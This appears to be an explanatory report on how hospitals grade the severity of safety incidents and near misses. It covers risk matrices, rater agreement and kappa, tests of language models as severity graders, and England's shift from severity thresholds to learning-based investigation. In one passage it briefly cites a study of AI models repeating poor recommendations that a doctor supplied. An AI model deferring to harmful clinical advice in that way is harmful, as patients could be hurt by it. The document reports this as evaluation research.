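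In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox argued that grids like the VA's can give very different risks the same score and can even rank a smaller risk above a larger one. The VA matrix has both problems. Its bottom three rows are identical, so a fatal event expected every two years scores the same as one expected every thirty. It would also give a 3 to an error that kills one patient in thirty years but only a 2 to one that permanently injures three patients every two years. Many people would think the second error was worse, since it would cause 45 permanent injuries over the same thirty years.

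The matrix's defenders can reply that it is only meant to choose cases for investigation. The National Patient Safety Foundation says the matrix's designers deliberately limited the effect of probability because it is usually the most subjective part of the score. One person can apply the matrix within 72 hours without waiting for a committee, and a hospital can always investigate more than the score requires. This is a reasonable defence of using the matrix for triage, but it doesn't justify adding up the scores or using them to divide a safety budget, because those uses depend on how much the risks differ.

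Workload is a more practical concern with grading by potential harm, since almost any fall or insulin error could be fatal in the worst case. The Foundation suggests reviewing common types of close call together every three or six months, which would let a team look for shared causes without investigating each close call separately.

### How far to trust reviewers

Knowing the outcome can distort a reviewer's judgement. After a patient dies, the steps that led to the death can seem obvious, and the error looks more dangerous than it did beforehand. Caplan, Posner and Cheney tested a related bias in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care* (1991) by giving 112 anaesthetists descriptions of real cases in which only the outcome varied. Changing the injury from temporary to permanent lowered the share of reviews that called the care appropriate by 31 percentage points.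 The anaesthetists were judging the quality of care, but a reviewer estimating potential harm may well be open to the same bias. In *Standard Elements in Studies of Adverse Events and Medical Error (SESAME)* (2026), Griffey, Adler and colleagues report that some researchers consider errors of omission especially prone to this bias.

A hospital can reduce this bias by hiding the outcome from reviewers, which the Dean and Barber method allows. The VA's "whichever is worse" rule offers only partial protection, because it stops a lucky escape from lowering the grade but still lets a bad outcome raise it.

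Severity is still hard to judge when the outcome is hidden. In *Incidence and Severity of Prescribing Errors in Parenteral Nutrition for Pediatric Inpatients*, Hermanspann, Schoberer and colleagues (2017) studied 118 errors that a pharmacist had caught in orders for intravenous feeding at a German hospital. Three senior neonatologists from other hospitals chose an NCC MERP category for each error as if it had reached the child. All three agreed on only 23 errors, all in category C, and at least two agreed on 85. For an order with 43% too much potassium chloride, they chose C, D and F. Hermanspann and colleagues attributed the disagreement partly to the difficulty of judging hypothetical harm and partly to the different standards in the experts' own hospitals.

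Averaging the judges' scores reduces random disagreement, but it can't correct for a panel that is harsh as a whole. The mean score in Brazil was 5.2, compared with 2.7 in Dean and Barber's study and 3.1 in a later German one. Assunção-Costa and colleagues could not explain the difference. The errors at their hospital may have been more dangerous, or the judges may have given higher scores. Potential-harm scores are therefore safer for ranking errors within one study than for comparing hospitals.

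In the 2025 study, 15 of the errors had a known outcome, and the average scores for the different outcome groups didn't overlap. This shows that panels can put errors in a sensible order, but not that they can estimate the probability of harm, because each case has only one outcome. A death, for example, doesn't show how many other patients would have survived the same error.

Given these weaknesses, potential harm is a poor replacement for actual harm but a useful addition to it. A hospital could record the two separately, using actual harm to count injuries and decide what to tell patients, and potential harm to choose which near misses to investigate.

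### Do minor errors predict grave ones?

The value of near-miss data depends partly on whether frequent, harmless errors can predict rare, serious ones. ERRORQUAKE tests whether minor AI errors predict grave ones. Regulators also have to decide whether to require reports of AI near misses.

The idea goes back to Herbert Heinrich, an American insurance safety expert who studied factory accidents and proposed in the 1930s that for every major injury there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents with no injury. *Quality indicators for ICU*, a set of Indian guidelines for intensive care, notes that people call this a "law" although it was only an estimate. Frank Bird later analysed about 1.75 million accidents and found roughly 600 near misses for each serious injury.

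A fixed ratio of harmless to serious errors would be useful to hospitals. As *Can the Heinrich ratio be used to predict harm from medication errors?* explains, serious harm is rare enough that it can take a long time to tell whether a safety measure has worked. If a hospital averages four serious medication errors a year, it will have two or fewer in almost one year in four by chance alone. Harmless errors are much more common, so hospitals could detect a real fall in their number sooner. Using them to judge whether serious harm has also fallen relies on the assumption that preventing minor incidents reduces major ones in proportion, which *Is the Principle of a Stable Heinrich Ratio a Myth?* (2008) examines.

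Published ratios of near misses to harmful events vary too much to support a single fixed ratio. The National Patient Safety Foundation puts close calls at 10 to 300 times the number of harmful events they precede. *Understanding nurses' experiences with near‐miss error reporting omissions in large hospitals* cites an estimate of about 7,700 near misses for each serious medical accident. Some of this gap must come from different definitions and reporting habits, so it doesn't prove that the underlying ratio varies.

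The Pennsylvania reports that Ro analysed give a better test because they cover different drugs within one reporting system. Ro's figures imply about 47 less serious reports for each serious error with high-alert drugs, and about 248 for each serious error with other drugs. Reporting habits could also differ between drugs, but a fivefold gap is hard to reconcile with one fixed ratio.

This matters when a hospital uses the total number of errors to measure safety. Suppose Pennsylvania's hospitals halved their errors with ordinary drugs, and the ratio of serious to less serious errors stayed the same within each drug group. Less serious errors would fall by 43%, but serious errors would fall by only 26%. Halving errors with high-alert drugs instead would prevent nearly as many serious errors (24%), but less serious errors would fall by only 7%. A hospital that looked only at the total would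 conclude that reducing high-alert drug errors had barely improved safety.

Near misses are more useful for finding specific dangers. One intercepted overdose can expose a faulty ordering screen, whatever the ratio of such catches to deaths, and a potential-harm grade helps a safety team pick out that report. But this works only if somebody notices the error. In the simulated resuscitations, staff noticed two of the 52 errors that reached the mannequin.

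## How well do raters agree on a severity grade?

A hospital's severity grade for actual or potential harm is only useful if another person would have chosen the same one. Researchers measure a scale's inter-rater reliability by having several people grade the same cases independently and checking how closely their grades match.

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of cases that two raters grade the same, but it can mislead when most cases fall into one grade. If a reviewer finds no harm in 97% of reports, a colleague who writes "no harm" on every report without reading any will agree with the reviewer 97% of the time.

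### Agreement beyond chance

Kappa (κ) corrects for the agreement that would happen by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means the reviewers agree no more often than if each had assigned grades at random while using each grade as often as they actually did.

Suppose two reviewers read 100 incident reports. They both say "no harm" for 95 and both say "harm" for 1. They split on the other 4, with each reviewer seeing harm in two reports where the other sees none. They agree on 96% of the reports. But each has said "no harm" 97 times and "harm" three times, so by chance alone they would agree on

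0.97 × 0.97 + 0.03 × 0.03 ≈ 0.942

of the reports. Kappa is therefore (0.96 − 0.942) / (1 − 0.942), or about 0.31. If they had instead agreed on 48 harmless reports and 48 harmful ones, and still split on 4, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.92. People call this the kappa paradox: the same 96% agreement can produce a high kappa or a low one, depending on how common each grade is.

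The low kappa does reflect a real weakness. Each reviewer rated three reports as harmful, but they agreed on only one. This hardly matters if a hospital only counts harmful reports, since it gets three from either reviewer. But if it investigates each one, the choice of reviewer would change two of the three cases it looks into.

*The incidence of avoidable healthcare-associated harm in prisons in England* (McFadzean, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) shows the same effect. GPs searched 7,147 prisoners' records for avoidable harm. In the 3,447 cases where two GPs' verdicts could be compared, they agreed 92.9% of the time on whether such harm was present, but kappa was only 0.12. These figures imply a chance agreement of about 91.9%, so the GPs did roughly one percentage point better than chance. If both GPs found harm about equally often, then when one found it, the other agreed only about one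 time in six. The figures cover whether there was any avoidable harm, not how severe it was, but a reviewer has to decide whether there was harm before choosing a tier.

McFadzean and colleagues also compared the GPs with the study team on 335 cases. Agreement was much lower, at 69.0%, but kappa was higher, at 0.37, because the verdicts were more evenly divided, which lowered chance agreement to about 51%. When they disagreed, the GPs often proposed harm where the team saw poor care that had hurt nobody. One-sided disagreement changes the total as well as the individual cases, so the amount of harm a study reports can depend on who has the final say.

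Kappa also comes in several versions. In free-marginal kappa, chance agreement depends on the number of grades available; with two grades, it is 50%. The first pair of reviewers' kappa would then be 0.92 instead of 0.31 for the same answers. Comparisons between studies are therefore rough, and a full table of who chose which grade is more informative than any single figure.

### How closely healthcare staff agree

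Several studies have asked healthcare staff to grade written cases. *Interrater agreement with a standard scheme for classifying medication errors* tested the NCC MERP index. Three others tested the AHRQ Harm Scale: *The reliability of AHRQ Common Format Harm Scales* (2015), *Accuracy of harm scores entered into an event reporting system* (Abbasi, Adornetto-Garcia and Johnston, 2015) and *Reliability of a rating scale to measure severity of adverse healthcare events* (Anatchkova, Harik and colleagues, 2013). In South Korea, *Differences in the perception of harm assessment among nurses* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2020) used seven grades adapted from the NCC MERP index.

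| Study | Raters | Cases | Scale | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Interrater agreement* | 101 contacts in the MEDMARX user database | 27 | NCC MERP, nine categories | 0.61 |
| *Interrater agreement* | The same answers, regrouped | 27 | NCC MERP, merged into six | 0.74 |
| *The reliability of AHRQ Common Format Harm Scales* | Quality, risk and safety managers, 2011 | 9 | AHRQ version 1.1 | 0.51 |
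| *The reliability of AHRQ Common Format Harm Scales* | Quality, risk and safety managers, 2012 | 9 | AHRQ version 1.2 | 0.47 |
| Abbasi and colleagues | Nurses | Several | AHRQ | 0.48 (as cited by Lee and colleagues) |
| Anatchkova and colleagues | Nine trained clinicians | 400 | AHRQ | 0.51 (free-marginal) |
| Lee and colleagues | 287 nurses at two hospitals | 9 | Seven grades based on NCC MERP | 0.21 |

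Researchers usually call a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and one of 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", but these labels are only conventions and don't show whether a scale is reliable enough for a particular job.

Agreement was highest for the NCC MERP index, although the estimate is imprecise because it rests on only 27 scenarios (the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.41 to 0.81). The raters were also contacts for a medication error reporting system, so they probably knew the index better than most hospital staff. The researchers randomly assigned them to use the index alone, a paper flowchart or a computerised one, and kappa was no higher with either flowchart. This is a little surprising, since a flowchart should at least make everyone answer the same questions in the same order. But raters can still disagree about the answers, such as whether an hour of dizziness counts as temporary harm.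 Kappa also measures agreement only within each group, so it might not have changed even if a flowchart had pushed everyone who used it towards a higher category.

The AHRQ results show how hard it is to fix a scale by rewording it. With version 1.1, managers struggled to distinguish an injury that only needed extra treatment from "temporary harm". Version 1.2 changed the levels, and managers then confused moderate harm with mild or severe harm. With each version, fewer than 60% of managers agreed on any one grade in three of the nine scenarios.

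The Korean nurses' answers were the most scattered. For a mislabelled specimen, 110 of the 287 chose moderate harm, 66 chose severe harm and 103 chose "sentinel event", which the questionnaire reserved for errors that may have contributed to a death. Lee and colleagues point out that the harm was unclear. Some nurses may have graded the harm that could result and others the harm that had occurred. Other answers are harder to explain this way. When a patient received a drug at the wrong time, 64 nurses chose one of the two near-miss grades, even though the error had reached the patient.

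Agreement also depends on the type of harm. In the study by Anatchkova and colleagues, three physicians, three nurses and three pharmacists agreed most when the patient had died and least when the harm was mild. Among the eight types of event, agreement on severity was good for infections but only fair for medication errors and blood transfusions.

Agreement on potential harm also varies by specialty. In *Chemotherapeutic errors in hospitalised cancer patients*, pairs of physicians judged how 138 intercepted prescriptions would have affected the patients. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.75 in haematology, 0.51 in oncology and 0.42 in pneumology. The study estimated that the interceptions prevented four to eight deaths, so even the count in its most serious category was uncertain by a factor of two.

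These surveys may make the scales look more reliable than they are in daily use. Researchers tend to choose scenarios from across the scale, whereas nearly all of Al-Noor's medication error reports were in category B. Such an uneven mix would usually lower kappa even if staff graded just as carefully. People grading written scenarios also don't face the missing notes and time pressure of a real ward, though a real reporter can look at the patient.

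### Near misses between tiers

Ordinary kappa penalizes all disagreements equally, so a disagreement between "mild" and "moderate" counts as much as one between "mild" and "death". Weighted kappa increases the penalty with the distance between the grades. A gap of two tiers carries twice the penalty of a gap of one in the linear version, and four times the penalty in the quadratic version.

In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models would repeat bad advice from a doctor. They wrote 259 poor recommendations for real published cases and had clinicians grade the potential harm of each on the five-level WHO scale. Two clinicians independently graded 114 of the recommendations and agreed on 78.1% of them, with a kappa of 0.72. Linear weighting raised the kappa to 0.81 and quadratic weighting to 0.88,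 which suggests that most of the 25 disagreements were between neighbouring tiers.

Weighted kappa is a fairer summary of agreement on an ordered scale, but it requires numerical distances between tiers, which an ordinal scale doesn't define. Linear weights treat the step from none to mild as equal to the step from severe to death. If a hospital investigates severe harm but not moderate harm, even a one-tier disagreement across that cutoff determines whether it investigates an incident. The hospital should measure agreement at the cutoff itself, because an average over the whole scale could hide a problem there.

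### What improves agreement, and what it costs

The easiest way to improve agreement is to use fewer tiers. Merging the nine NCC MERP categories into six raised kappa from 0.61 to 0.74, because raters who had picked different but similar categories now counted as agreeing. But a shorter scale doesn't always help. The AHRQ scale went from seven points in version 1.1 to five in version 1.2, and kappa fell slightly, although the raters and the wording had also changed.

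Merging tiers also loses information. Reducing the NCC MERP index to "harm" and "no harm" would put all but 13 of the 35,050 graded Saudi antipsychotic reports into one group. In a hospital with more serious errors, the "harm" group would include both a brief rash and a death. Nobody can recover the detailed grade from a merged one, so it makes sense to record the detailed grade and merge categories only when publishing the figures. Staff would still have to make difficult choices between detailed grades, but readers wouldn't have to rely on those choices.

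Training can produce very close agreement in a small team. For *Short- and long-term effects of an electronic medication management system*, a study of children's prescriptions, pharmacists graded the same records and then met to discuss where they differed. The researchers tested them against the most experienced member of the team before they collected data. The lowest kappa for severity was 0.76 in that test and 1.0 a year later. The study had no untrained group, so some of the agreement may have come from choosing capable people. The pharmacists could also have learned one colleague's habits, in which case two hospitals could each train their staff to perfect agreement and still grade the same error differently.

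It is hard to give this sort of practice to everyone who files reports. Almost all the Korean nurses had received patient-safety training, typically for one to four hours, and 180 of them said it had covered the grades and criteria for reporting incidents. Their kappa was still 0.21. Lee and colleagues recommend practical training in grading itself. Experience may help a little. The more experienced managers reached 0.58 on version 1.2 of the AHRQ scale, compared with 0.47 overall, but Anatchkova and colleagues found that experience didn't consistently make raters more reliable.

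The evidence for using more raters is stronger. Anatchkova and colleagues estimated that the average grade from more than two raters would have a reliability of 0.85, even though kappa among their nine clinicians was only 0.51. Both figures can hold because kappa measures whether two people chose exactly the same tier, while the reliability estimate, like Dean and Barber's for potential harm, describes the average grade. If one rater chooses "mild" and another "moderate", they don't match, but their average is still far from "death". Applying Dean and Barber's formula in reverse to a panel of three gives a reliability of about 0.65 for a single rater. The rater's profession made less difference, and pharmacists were only slightly more consistent than physicians or nurses.

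If a second person spent five minutes on each of the roughly 740,000 graded incidents that NHS England counted in the first quarter of 2026, this would take about 61,700 hours of staff time. Hospitals could instead ask for a second opinion only on cases near an important boundary between grades and on a random sample of the rest.

Anchor cases are examples that experts have graded in advance so that raters can compare new cases with them. The worked examples for the VA's safety assessment code serve this purpose. Anchor cases can show where the line between two grades falls, which a definition often can't. For example, a rater unsure how to grade an hour of dizziness could look for an example with a similar patient. None of the surveys in the table tested anchor cases, so their effect on human raters is less certain than the effect of adding raters. Anchor cases also take effort to write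 and need to match the official rules, which the VA's examples don't always do.

Adjudication settles disagreements after grading. In *A cost–benefit analysis of hospital-wide medication reviews*, a second pharmacist regraded each problem, the two discussed any difference, and a third joined them if they couldn't agree. This gives every case a grade but takes two or three pharmacists. A majority vote needs no discussion but can leave cases unresolved. Hermanspann and colleagues had three neonatologists judge 118 errors in intravenous feeding orders. They dropped the 33 errors without a majority from the main analysis and discussed them separately. Leaving such cases out can distort the overall picture, since cases that divide experts are unlikely to be typical.

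A fixed rule can also settle ties. Lopez and colleagues kept the more severe of two grades, which is cautious but pushes grades upwards as raters are added. Suppose each rater has a 10% chance of grading a mild case as moderate, independently of the others. Out of 100 mild cases, one rater would grade 10 as moderate on average. Keeping the highest grade would raise that to 19 with two raters and about 27 with three.

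Whichever method a team uses, the final grades don't show how well the raters agreed. *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (2026) tested medical AI models in several languages. Two people independently judged whether answers were harmful and agreed 82.8% of the time, with a kappa of 0.22. In nearly all the disagreements, the first rater saw harm and the second didn't, mostly where a model had replied to an emergency in Hausa with evasive or unintelligible text. The instructions hadn't said whether a useless answer to an emergency counts as harmful. The raters settled on final labels, but the study still gives 0.22 as the reliability of its harm grades. Reporting only the final labels would have hidden the gap in the instructions, which the low kappa helped to expose.

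### Can language models grade severity?

A language model could serve as the second rater that hospitals can't afford. AI researchers already use models to grade thousands of answers that no team of clinicians has time to read, but the evidence suggests that models are better at recognising an error than at judging how bad it is.

*Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (2026) had two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and o4-mini, judge the same 1,500 pairs of observations. Their kappa was 0.86 for whether an answer was accurate, 0.60 for whether it was harmful and 0.37 for how severe the harm was. The kappa paradox may explain part of the drop, since around six in ten harmful answers were of moderate severity. *Classifying Patient Complaints Using Artificial Intelligence–Powered Large Language Models* found a similar pattern with two older models.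 GPT-4o mini chose the right broad subject for 79.4% of complaints (kappa 0.62) and the right level of harm for 74.2%, but kappa for harm was only 0.16. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did about the same.

Detailed written criteria seem to improve agreement a great deal. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied AI tools that write up medical consultations, and needed to grade how much it mattered if a note left out a given fact. Two frontier models had a kappa of 0.18 without written criteria, while a different pair reached 0.66 with them. The comparison isn't clean, because the second test also used different facts. The first pair came from the same model family, which might have been expected to make agreement easier. The criteria also made the models grade more severely.

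Fox and colleagues then checked the criteria against two clinicians, one of whom co-wrote the study. The clinicians' grades matched exactly in 25 of 32 cases and were never more than one grade away. That is encouraging, but the benchmark has only three grades (critical, supporting and peripheral), so a larger error would mean confusing critical with peripheral. Where the two models disagreed, the benchmark used the lower grade, the opposite of Lopez and colleagues' rule. Two studies with the same disagreements could therefore report different amounts of severe harm.

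Models can also track human scores closely while getting the order of errors wrong. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?*, asked 25 students to score image captions that each contained one mistake. The students rated the wrong gender as the worst mistake, followed by the wrong colour of clothing, the wrong age and the wrong type of clothing. When both saw only text, DeepSeek-V3's scores had a correlation of 0.78 with the students', the highest of the four models tested. Yet it rated colour mistakes as milder than age mistakes, as did two of the other models. Only Doubao reproduced the human order, but it barely distinguished some types of mistake that people saw as clearly different. An earlier experiment of the same kind found that people rated colour mistakes the worst, so the human order is not fixed either. Caption mistakes are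 also very different from medical errors, which can hurt people. Still, the result is a good reason to check a model's ranking of errors as well as its overall correlation with people.

Some tests of a model's severity grades check only part of the scale. *MHSafeEval* (2026) uses a model to grade harm in simulated counselling on a scale up to 5. Two experts read 100 of the conversations and judged only whether each was harmful. When grades of 2 or above counted as harmful, the model's verdicts matched theirs 77.9% to 86.8% of the time, with a kappa of 0.33 to 0.39. This comparison tests the line between 1 and 2, but not whether a 5 is worse than a 3. The automatic grader in the medical benchmark *First, do NOHARM* (2025) doesn't have to choose a severity grade, because the scoring guides already attach a harm tier to each mistake. The grader agreed with physicians at least as closely as they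 agreed with one another (a mean kappa of 0.78).

*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) provides a stronger test. Clinicians and a GPT-4o judge used the same categories to rate chatbots' responses to people who might be suicidal. The categories included "best practice", "suboptimal but low potential for harm" and "high potential for harm". Reliability was 0.76 with the model included, almost the same as among the clinicians alone, so by this measure the model rated about as well as another clinician.

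The kinds of mistake matter more than the average here. Across 1,350 pairs of ratings, *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* found 61 in which only the clinician rated the potential for harm as high, and 53 in which only the model did. In 46 of those 53, the clinician had chosen "best practice", the opposite end of the scale. The paper also tested other models as judges against the clinicians' consensus. Of the 106 responses with a high potential for harm, GPT-5.2 identified 90 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified 82. A hospital might accept that from a tool that flags cases for human review, but it would be a poor result for a tool that makes the final decision.

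Another approach is to use several models as a jury. In *No-Harm-Jury*, Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa (2026) had five smaller models score 2,849 medical answers from 0 to 1 on seven kinds of harm, including misinformation, distress and unnecessary cost. They took the median of the five scores so that one harsh or lenient model could not decide the result. The harshest model, Gemma3-27B, scored answers more than twice as high on average as the most lenient, Ministral-14B. Yet their scores had the highest correlation of any pair, at 0.53, so they partly agreed on which answers were worse while disagreeing about how bad they were. Another model, OLMo-32B, used just three values for 98.5% of its scores, so the continuous scale gave little more detail than three tiers would have.

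A median can't correct a mistake that most of the jurors share, and adding jurors won't help if they all learned from similar text. Ministral-14B had also written the answers it was judging, which may explain some of its leniency. The jury classed 13.4% of the answers to one set of exam questions as critical, but Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa had no physicians' grades to compare with this figure and say medical professionals need to check it. The figure is more doubtful because a median of 0.4 made an answer critical, although the jurors' instructions defined scores up to 0.5 as acceptable.

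Using a single model for every report would remove the differences between nurses, but a harsh model would raise the harm figures for the whole hospital rather than for one ward. If the hospital switched from a model like Ministral-14B to one like Gemma3-27B halfway through a year, its recorded harm could rise sharply with no change in care. Regrading a sample of old reports with the new model would show how much of the rise came from the switch.

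## Why did England's health service stop using severity to decide what to investigate?

Disagreement over an incident's severity matters most when severity determines whether anyone investigates. That was the case in England from 2010, when the NHS got its first national rules on "serious incidents", until NHS England phased those rules out in 2023. Hospitals now choose most investigations by how much they expect to learn.

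### The Serious Incident Framework

The last version of the old rules was NHS England's *Serious Incident Framework* (2015). It defined serious incidents as events whose consequences, or potential for learning, were great enough to justify extra resources. The detailed criteria mostly described bad outcomes. They included unexpected or avoidable deaths, and injuries that caused serious harm or needed treatment to prevent serious harm. Serious harm included permanent harm, pain that lasted more than 12 weeks, and psychological harm likely to last at least 28 days. The list also covered abuse, never events, threats to a hospital's ability to provide acceptable care, and prolonged bad press. A near miss could qualify if it was likely to happen again and could do serious harm.

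If a tenfold insulin overdose left a patient with brain damage, the hospital had two working days to tell its commissioner, the body that paid for the patient's care. Within about three days, a clinician who hadn't treated the patient reviewed the case to confirm that it was serious and decide what level of investigation it needed. A small team investigated the case, or a multidisciplinary team if it was complex. The team had 60 working days to complete a root cause analysis and write a report and an action plan. If people were likely to doubt the hospital's objectivity, independent investigators did this instead and had six months. The commissioner closed the case once it was satisfied with the report. If care turned out not to have contributed to the outcome, the hospital and commissioner could agree to downgrade the incident.

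Earlier NHS rules sorted serious incidents into grades, but people often chose a grade without a clear rationale, which led to arguments and inconsistent investigations. In 2015 NHS England abolished those grades and kept only the distinction between serious incidents and the rest. Hospitals and commissioners still had to judge borderline cases.

### Why the threshold failed

In March 2018 NHS Improvement, which then oversaw NHS hospitals, began asking staff, patients and others how investigations should change. Its paper *The future of NHS patient safety investigations* describes the problems that prompted this: investigation reports were generally poor, the people affected often lacked support, and hospitals did not make improvements. The paper attributes these problems partly to a defensive culture.

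The number of investigations was part of the problem. For *Closing investigations* (2025), Mesinioti, Macrae and colleagues interviewed 49 staff at six NHS trusts, the organisations that run hospitals and other services. The trusts with published figures each reported between 8,000 and 19,000 incidents in 2022–23. If just 1% of 10,000 reports counted as serious, a trust would have to start about two investigations a week. Severe outcomes also come at irregular intervals, so a trust couldn't easily match its investigators' time to the work. The paper describes an "industry of investigations" in which closing cases on time could matter more than learning from them. The interviews took place while trusts were moving to the new rules, which may have made some staff harsher about the old ones.

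Many of these investigations also repeated earlier findings. Ottewill (2022), in *PSIRF*, a blog post by a former head of a hospital safety team, recalls repeated investigations of similar incidents that taught staff little. The first investigation of a fall might find that patients can't reach the call bell. The tenth might find the same thing, but a severity threshold would still require a report if the patient had broken a hip, and the report would take time that staff could have spent moving the call bells.

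A severity threshold can also leave out low-harm incidents that share a cause. If a badly designed computer system delays medicines on every ward, it may cause hundreds of minor incidents, none of which counts as serious. Investigating them together could be more useful than writing another report on a fall, but the threshold wouldn't trigger that investigation.

NHS England had anticipated some of these problems. The 2015 framework warned against treating every fall or severe pressure ulcer as a serious incident, and it let hospitals skip a separate investigation if they were already fixing the cause of similar cases. *How were patient safety incidents responded to* (2025) describes the framework as partly a response to complaints that health services "collect too much and do too little" with incident reports. But a commissioner can check whether a hospital met a deadline much more easily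 than whether it learned anything. According to its *Serious Incident framework* page, NHS England lifted the 60-day deadline at the start of the pandemic and never reinstated it.

### Choosing by what a hospital can learn

NHS England's *Patient Safety Incident Response Framework*, published in August 2022, removed the "serious incident" class and its threshold. It argues that repeatedly responding to incidents because they meet a subjective definition of harm teaches little that is new. Investigation is now one of several possible responses.

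Each organisation writes a plan for the next 12 to 18 months. NHS England's *Guide to responding proportionately to patient safety incidents* (2022, updated September 2025) sets out four steps. The organisation examines its incident reports, complaints and other data, lists the main safety problems they reveal, checks what it is already doing about each one, and decides how to respond to future cases. Patients' representatives and regulators help draw up the list. The integrated care board, a regional NHS body that plans and pays for care, must agree the plan, and the organisation must publish it.

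A hospital decides whether to investigate an incident mainly by asking if it already understands the cause. Suppose a patient breaks a hip in a fall on a ward where earlier investigations found why patients were falling and staff are fixing the cause. The hospital can record the fall, talk to the patient and put its effort into finishing that work. If a nurse catches a new infusion pump delivering ten times the set dose, and nobody knows why, the hospital might investigate fully even though no patient was hurt.

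Hospitals also have quicker options. In a "swarm huddle", staff gather at the scene as soon as possible to work out what happened. In an after action review, they discuss what they expected, what happened, why the two differed and what they can learn. Most responses should take one to three months, and none should take more than six. The plan isn't binding, so a hospital can still investigate an unexpected kind of incident that isn't in it.

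### The triggers that survived

Some events still require a particular response whatever the hospital's plan says. The main ones in the NHS England guide are below.

| Event | Required response |
|---|---|
| A death that was probably due to problems in care | The hospital investigates |
| The death of a patient detained under the Mental Health Act, or to whom the Mental Capacity Act applies, if problems in care may have played a part | The hospital investigates |
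| A maternal death, a stillbirth during labour, a death in the first week of life, or a possible severe brain injury in a newborn | The hospital refers the case for independent investigation |
| A killing by a mental health patient | A regional team considers an independent investigation |
| A death in prison or police custody | An ombudsman or the police watchdog investigates |
| The death of a child or of someone with a learning disability | A specialist programme reviews the death |
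| A never event | The hospital chooses a proportionate response |

Most of these triggers come from other policies or regulations, and several serve purposes besides learning. Work under the 2022 framework is separate from any inquiry into blame or the cause of death, so it couldn't replace an ombudsman's investigation of a death in custody. That investigation has to hold the authorities to account even if the hospital has nothing new to learn.

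Never events are unusual in being an unconditional trigger, meaning a type of event that hospitals must escalate whether or not it did harm. Many do no serious lasting harm. NHS England's *Never Events framework* consultation report defines them as wholly preventable because strong national safeguards exist, such as a connector that physically stops someone giving a drug by the wrong route. If someone gives the drug by that route anyway, the safeguard has failed or nobody was using it, and that is worth knowing even if the patient is fine.

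This reasoning depends on the safeguards being strong, and a review found that they weren't for some events on the list. In the 2024 consultation, only 8% of the 854 respondents thought the framework was effective, and 66% considered it unfit for purpose. Respondents to a consultation aren't a representative sample, but support was still strikingly low. NHS England also found that the name "never events" encouraged blame, because people took it to mean the worst kind of incident.

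The new rules still required a full investigation of every never event when they came out in 2022. By September 2025 the guide had dropped that requirement, although hospitals must still record never events while NHS England develops a replacement. Higgs LLP's *What do NHS Never Events mean for patients* quotes provisional NHS figures showing 403 incidents that met the criteria in the year to March 2026. That is a small number to investigate nationally, so the case for dropping the requirement rests more on how little the NHS learned from the investigations than on their cost.

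### What has happened since

Seventeen organisations tried an early version of the new framework, and an independent evaluation found widespread support for it. The fullest later account is *Investigating under the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework (PSIRF)*, published in October 2025 by the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates safety problems across the NHS and trains its staff. The report is based on interviews with 18 HSSIB investigators and teachers, so its account of hospital staff's views is second-hand. It also includes little about whether patients are safer.

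According to HSSIB, hospitals now carry out fewer investigations, and staff find the workload more manageable. One interviewee compared the old system to "a sausage factory". Hospitals now mainly use after action reviews for incidents they would once have investigated. But they sometimes choose between a review and an investigation on very little information, and they vary in how well they follow up the recommendations from reviews. Staff were also unsure what a "proportionate" response meant in practice, and HSSIB suggested that NHS England give practical guidance on how to choose one.

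A lack of training and money has also limited the change. By July 2025, 21,952 NHS staff had enrolled on HSSIB's main course, but only 6,598 had completed it. The new framework came with no central funding, so some trusts set up dedicated safety teams while others gave investigations to clinicians who already had full-time jobs. The NHS abandoned the old system partly because its investigations were poor, and doing fewer investigations won't make them better if the people responsible still lack time and training.

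Pressure to investigate also comes from outside the hospital. Coroners often expect a full investigation report for an inquest, which establishes how someone died, even though safety investigations are meant to find ways to prevent further incidents. The law firm Weightmans, citing a Health Service Journal article from July 2025, says some trusts have begun running parallel investigations under the old framework to satisfy coroners. Families may also want to know why nobody is investigating what happened to them, and staff told HSSIB's teams that this was hard to explain.

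### Could grave cases go unexamined?

In *A new approach to patient safety incident response*, Fowler (2022) welcomed the "freedom and discretion" that organisations would have under the new framework. Critics worry that a hospital could use this freedom to avoid examining its worst failures. The Oxford epidemiologist Carl Heneghan contrasts 370 confirmed never events in 2023–24 with more than 20,000 serious incidents that he says went "unnoticed and uninvestigated". "Unnoticed" is hard to accept, since somebody must have recorded these incidents for anyone to count them, but it is fair to ask whether hospitals examined them properly.

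The rules do leave a gap for severe harm short of death. Suppose an antibiotic overdose makes an adult permanently deaf. The 2015 framework would have required an investigation, but none of the triggers in the table applies. If the hospital already has a plan to prevent such overdoses, it may decide that another investigation would add little. That could be sensible, or it could be an excuse not to ask why the plan didn't protect this patient.

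The rules are stricter for deaths, but an investigation is compulsory only after somebody decides that problems in care probably caused the death. A quick review of the notes may miss what a full investigation would have found. Hospitals also no longer need a regional board to sign off their reports, so a bad decision may be less likely to be caught. The boards told HSSIB's teams that they felt more detached from their hospitals and knew less about incidents there. The boards also have to halve their running costs, which will make close oversight harder.

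### Telling someone and investigating

The United States has kept a severity threshold for investigations. The Joint Commission, which accredits more than 23,000 healthcare organisations, introduced its rules on "sentinel events" in 1996. Its *Sentinel Event Policy* (2026) defines these as safety events that reach a patient and cause death, severe harm or permanent harm. The healthcare organisation must carry out a thorough analysis, usually a root cause analysis, and prepare a plan to correct the problem within 45 business days. A sentinel event doesn't affect accreditation, but deliberately failing to respond to one can.

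An accredited American hospital would therefore analyse the antibiotic overdose. It would also analyse every fall that breaks a bone while staff are on duty, however many similar falls it had already analysed. This is close to the blanket rule that NHS England warned against in 2015.

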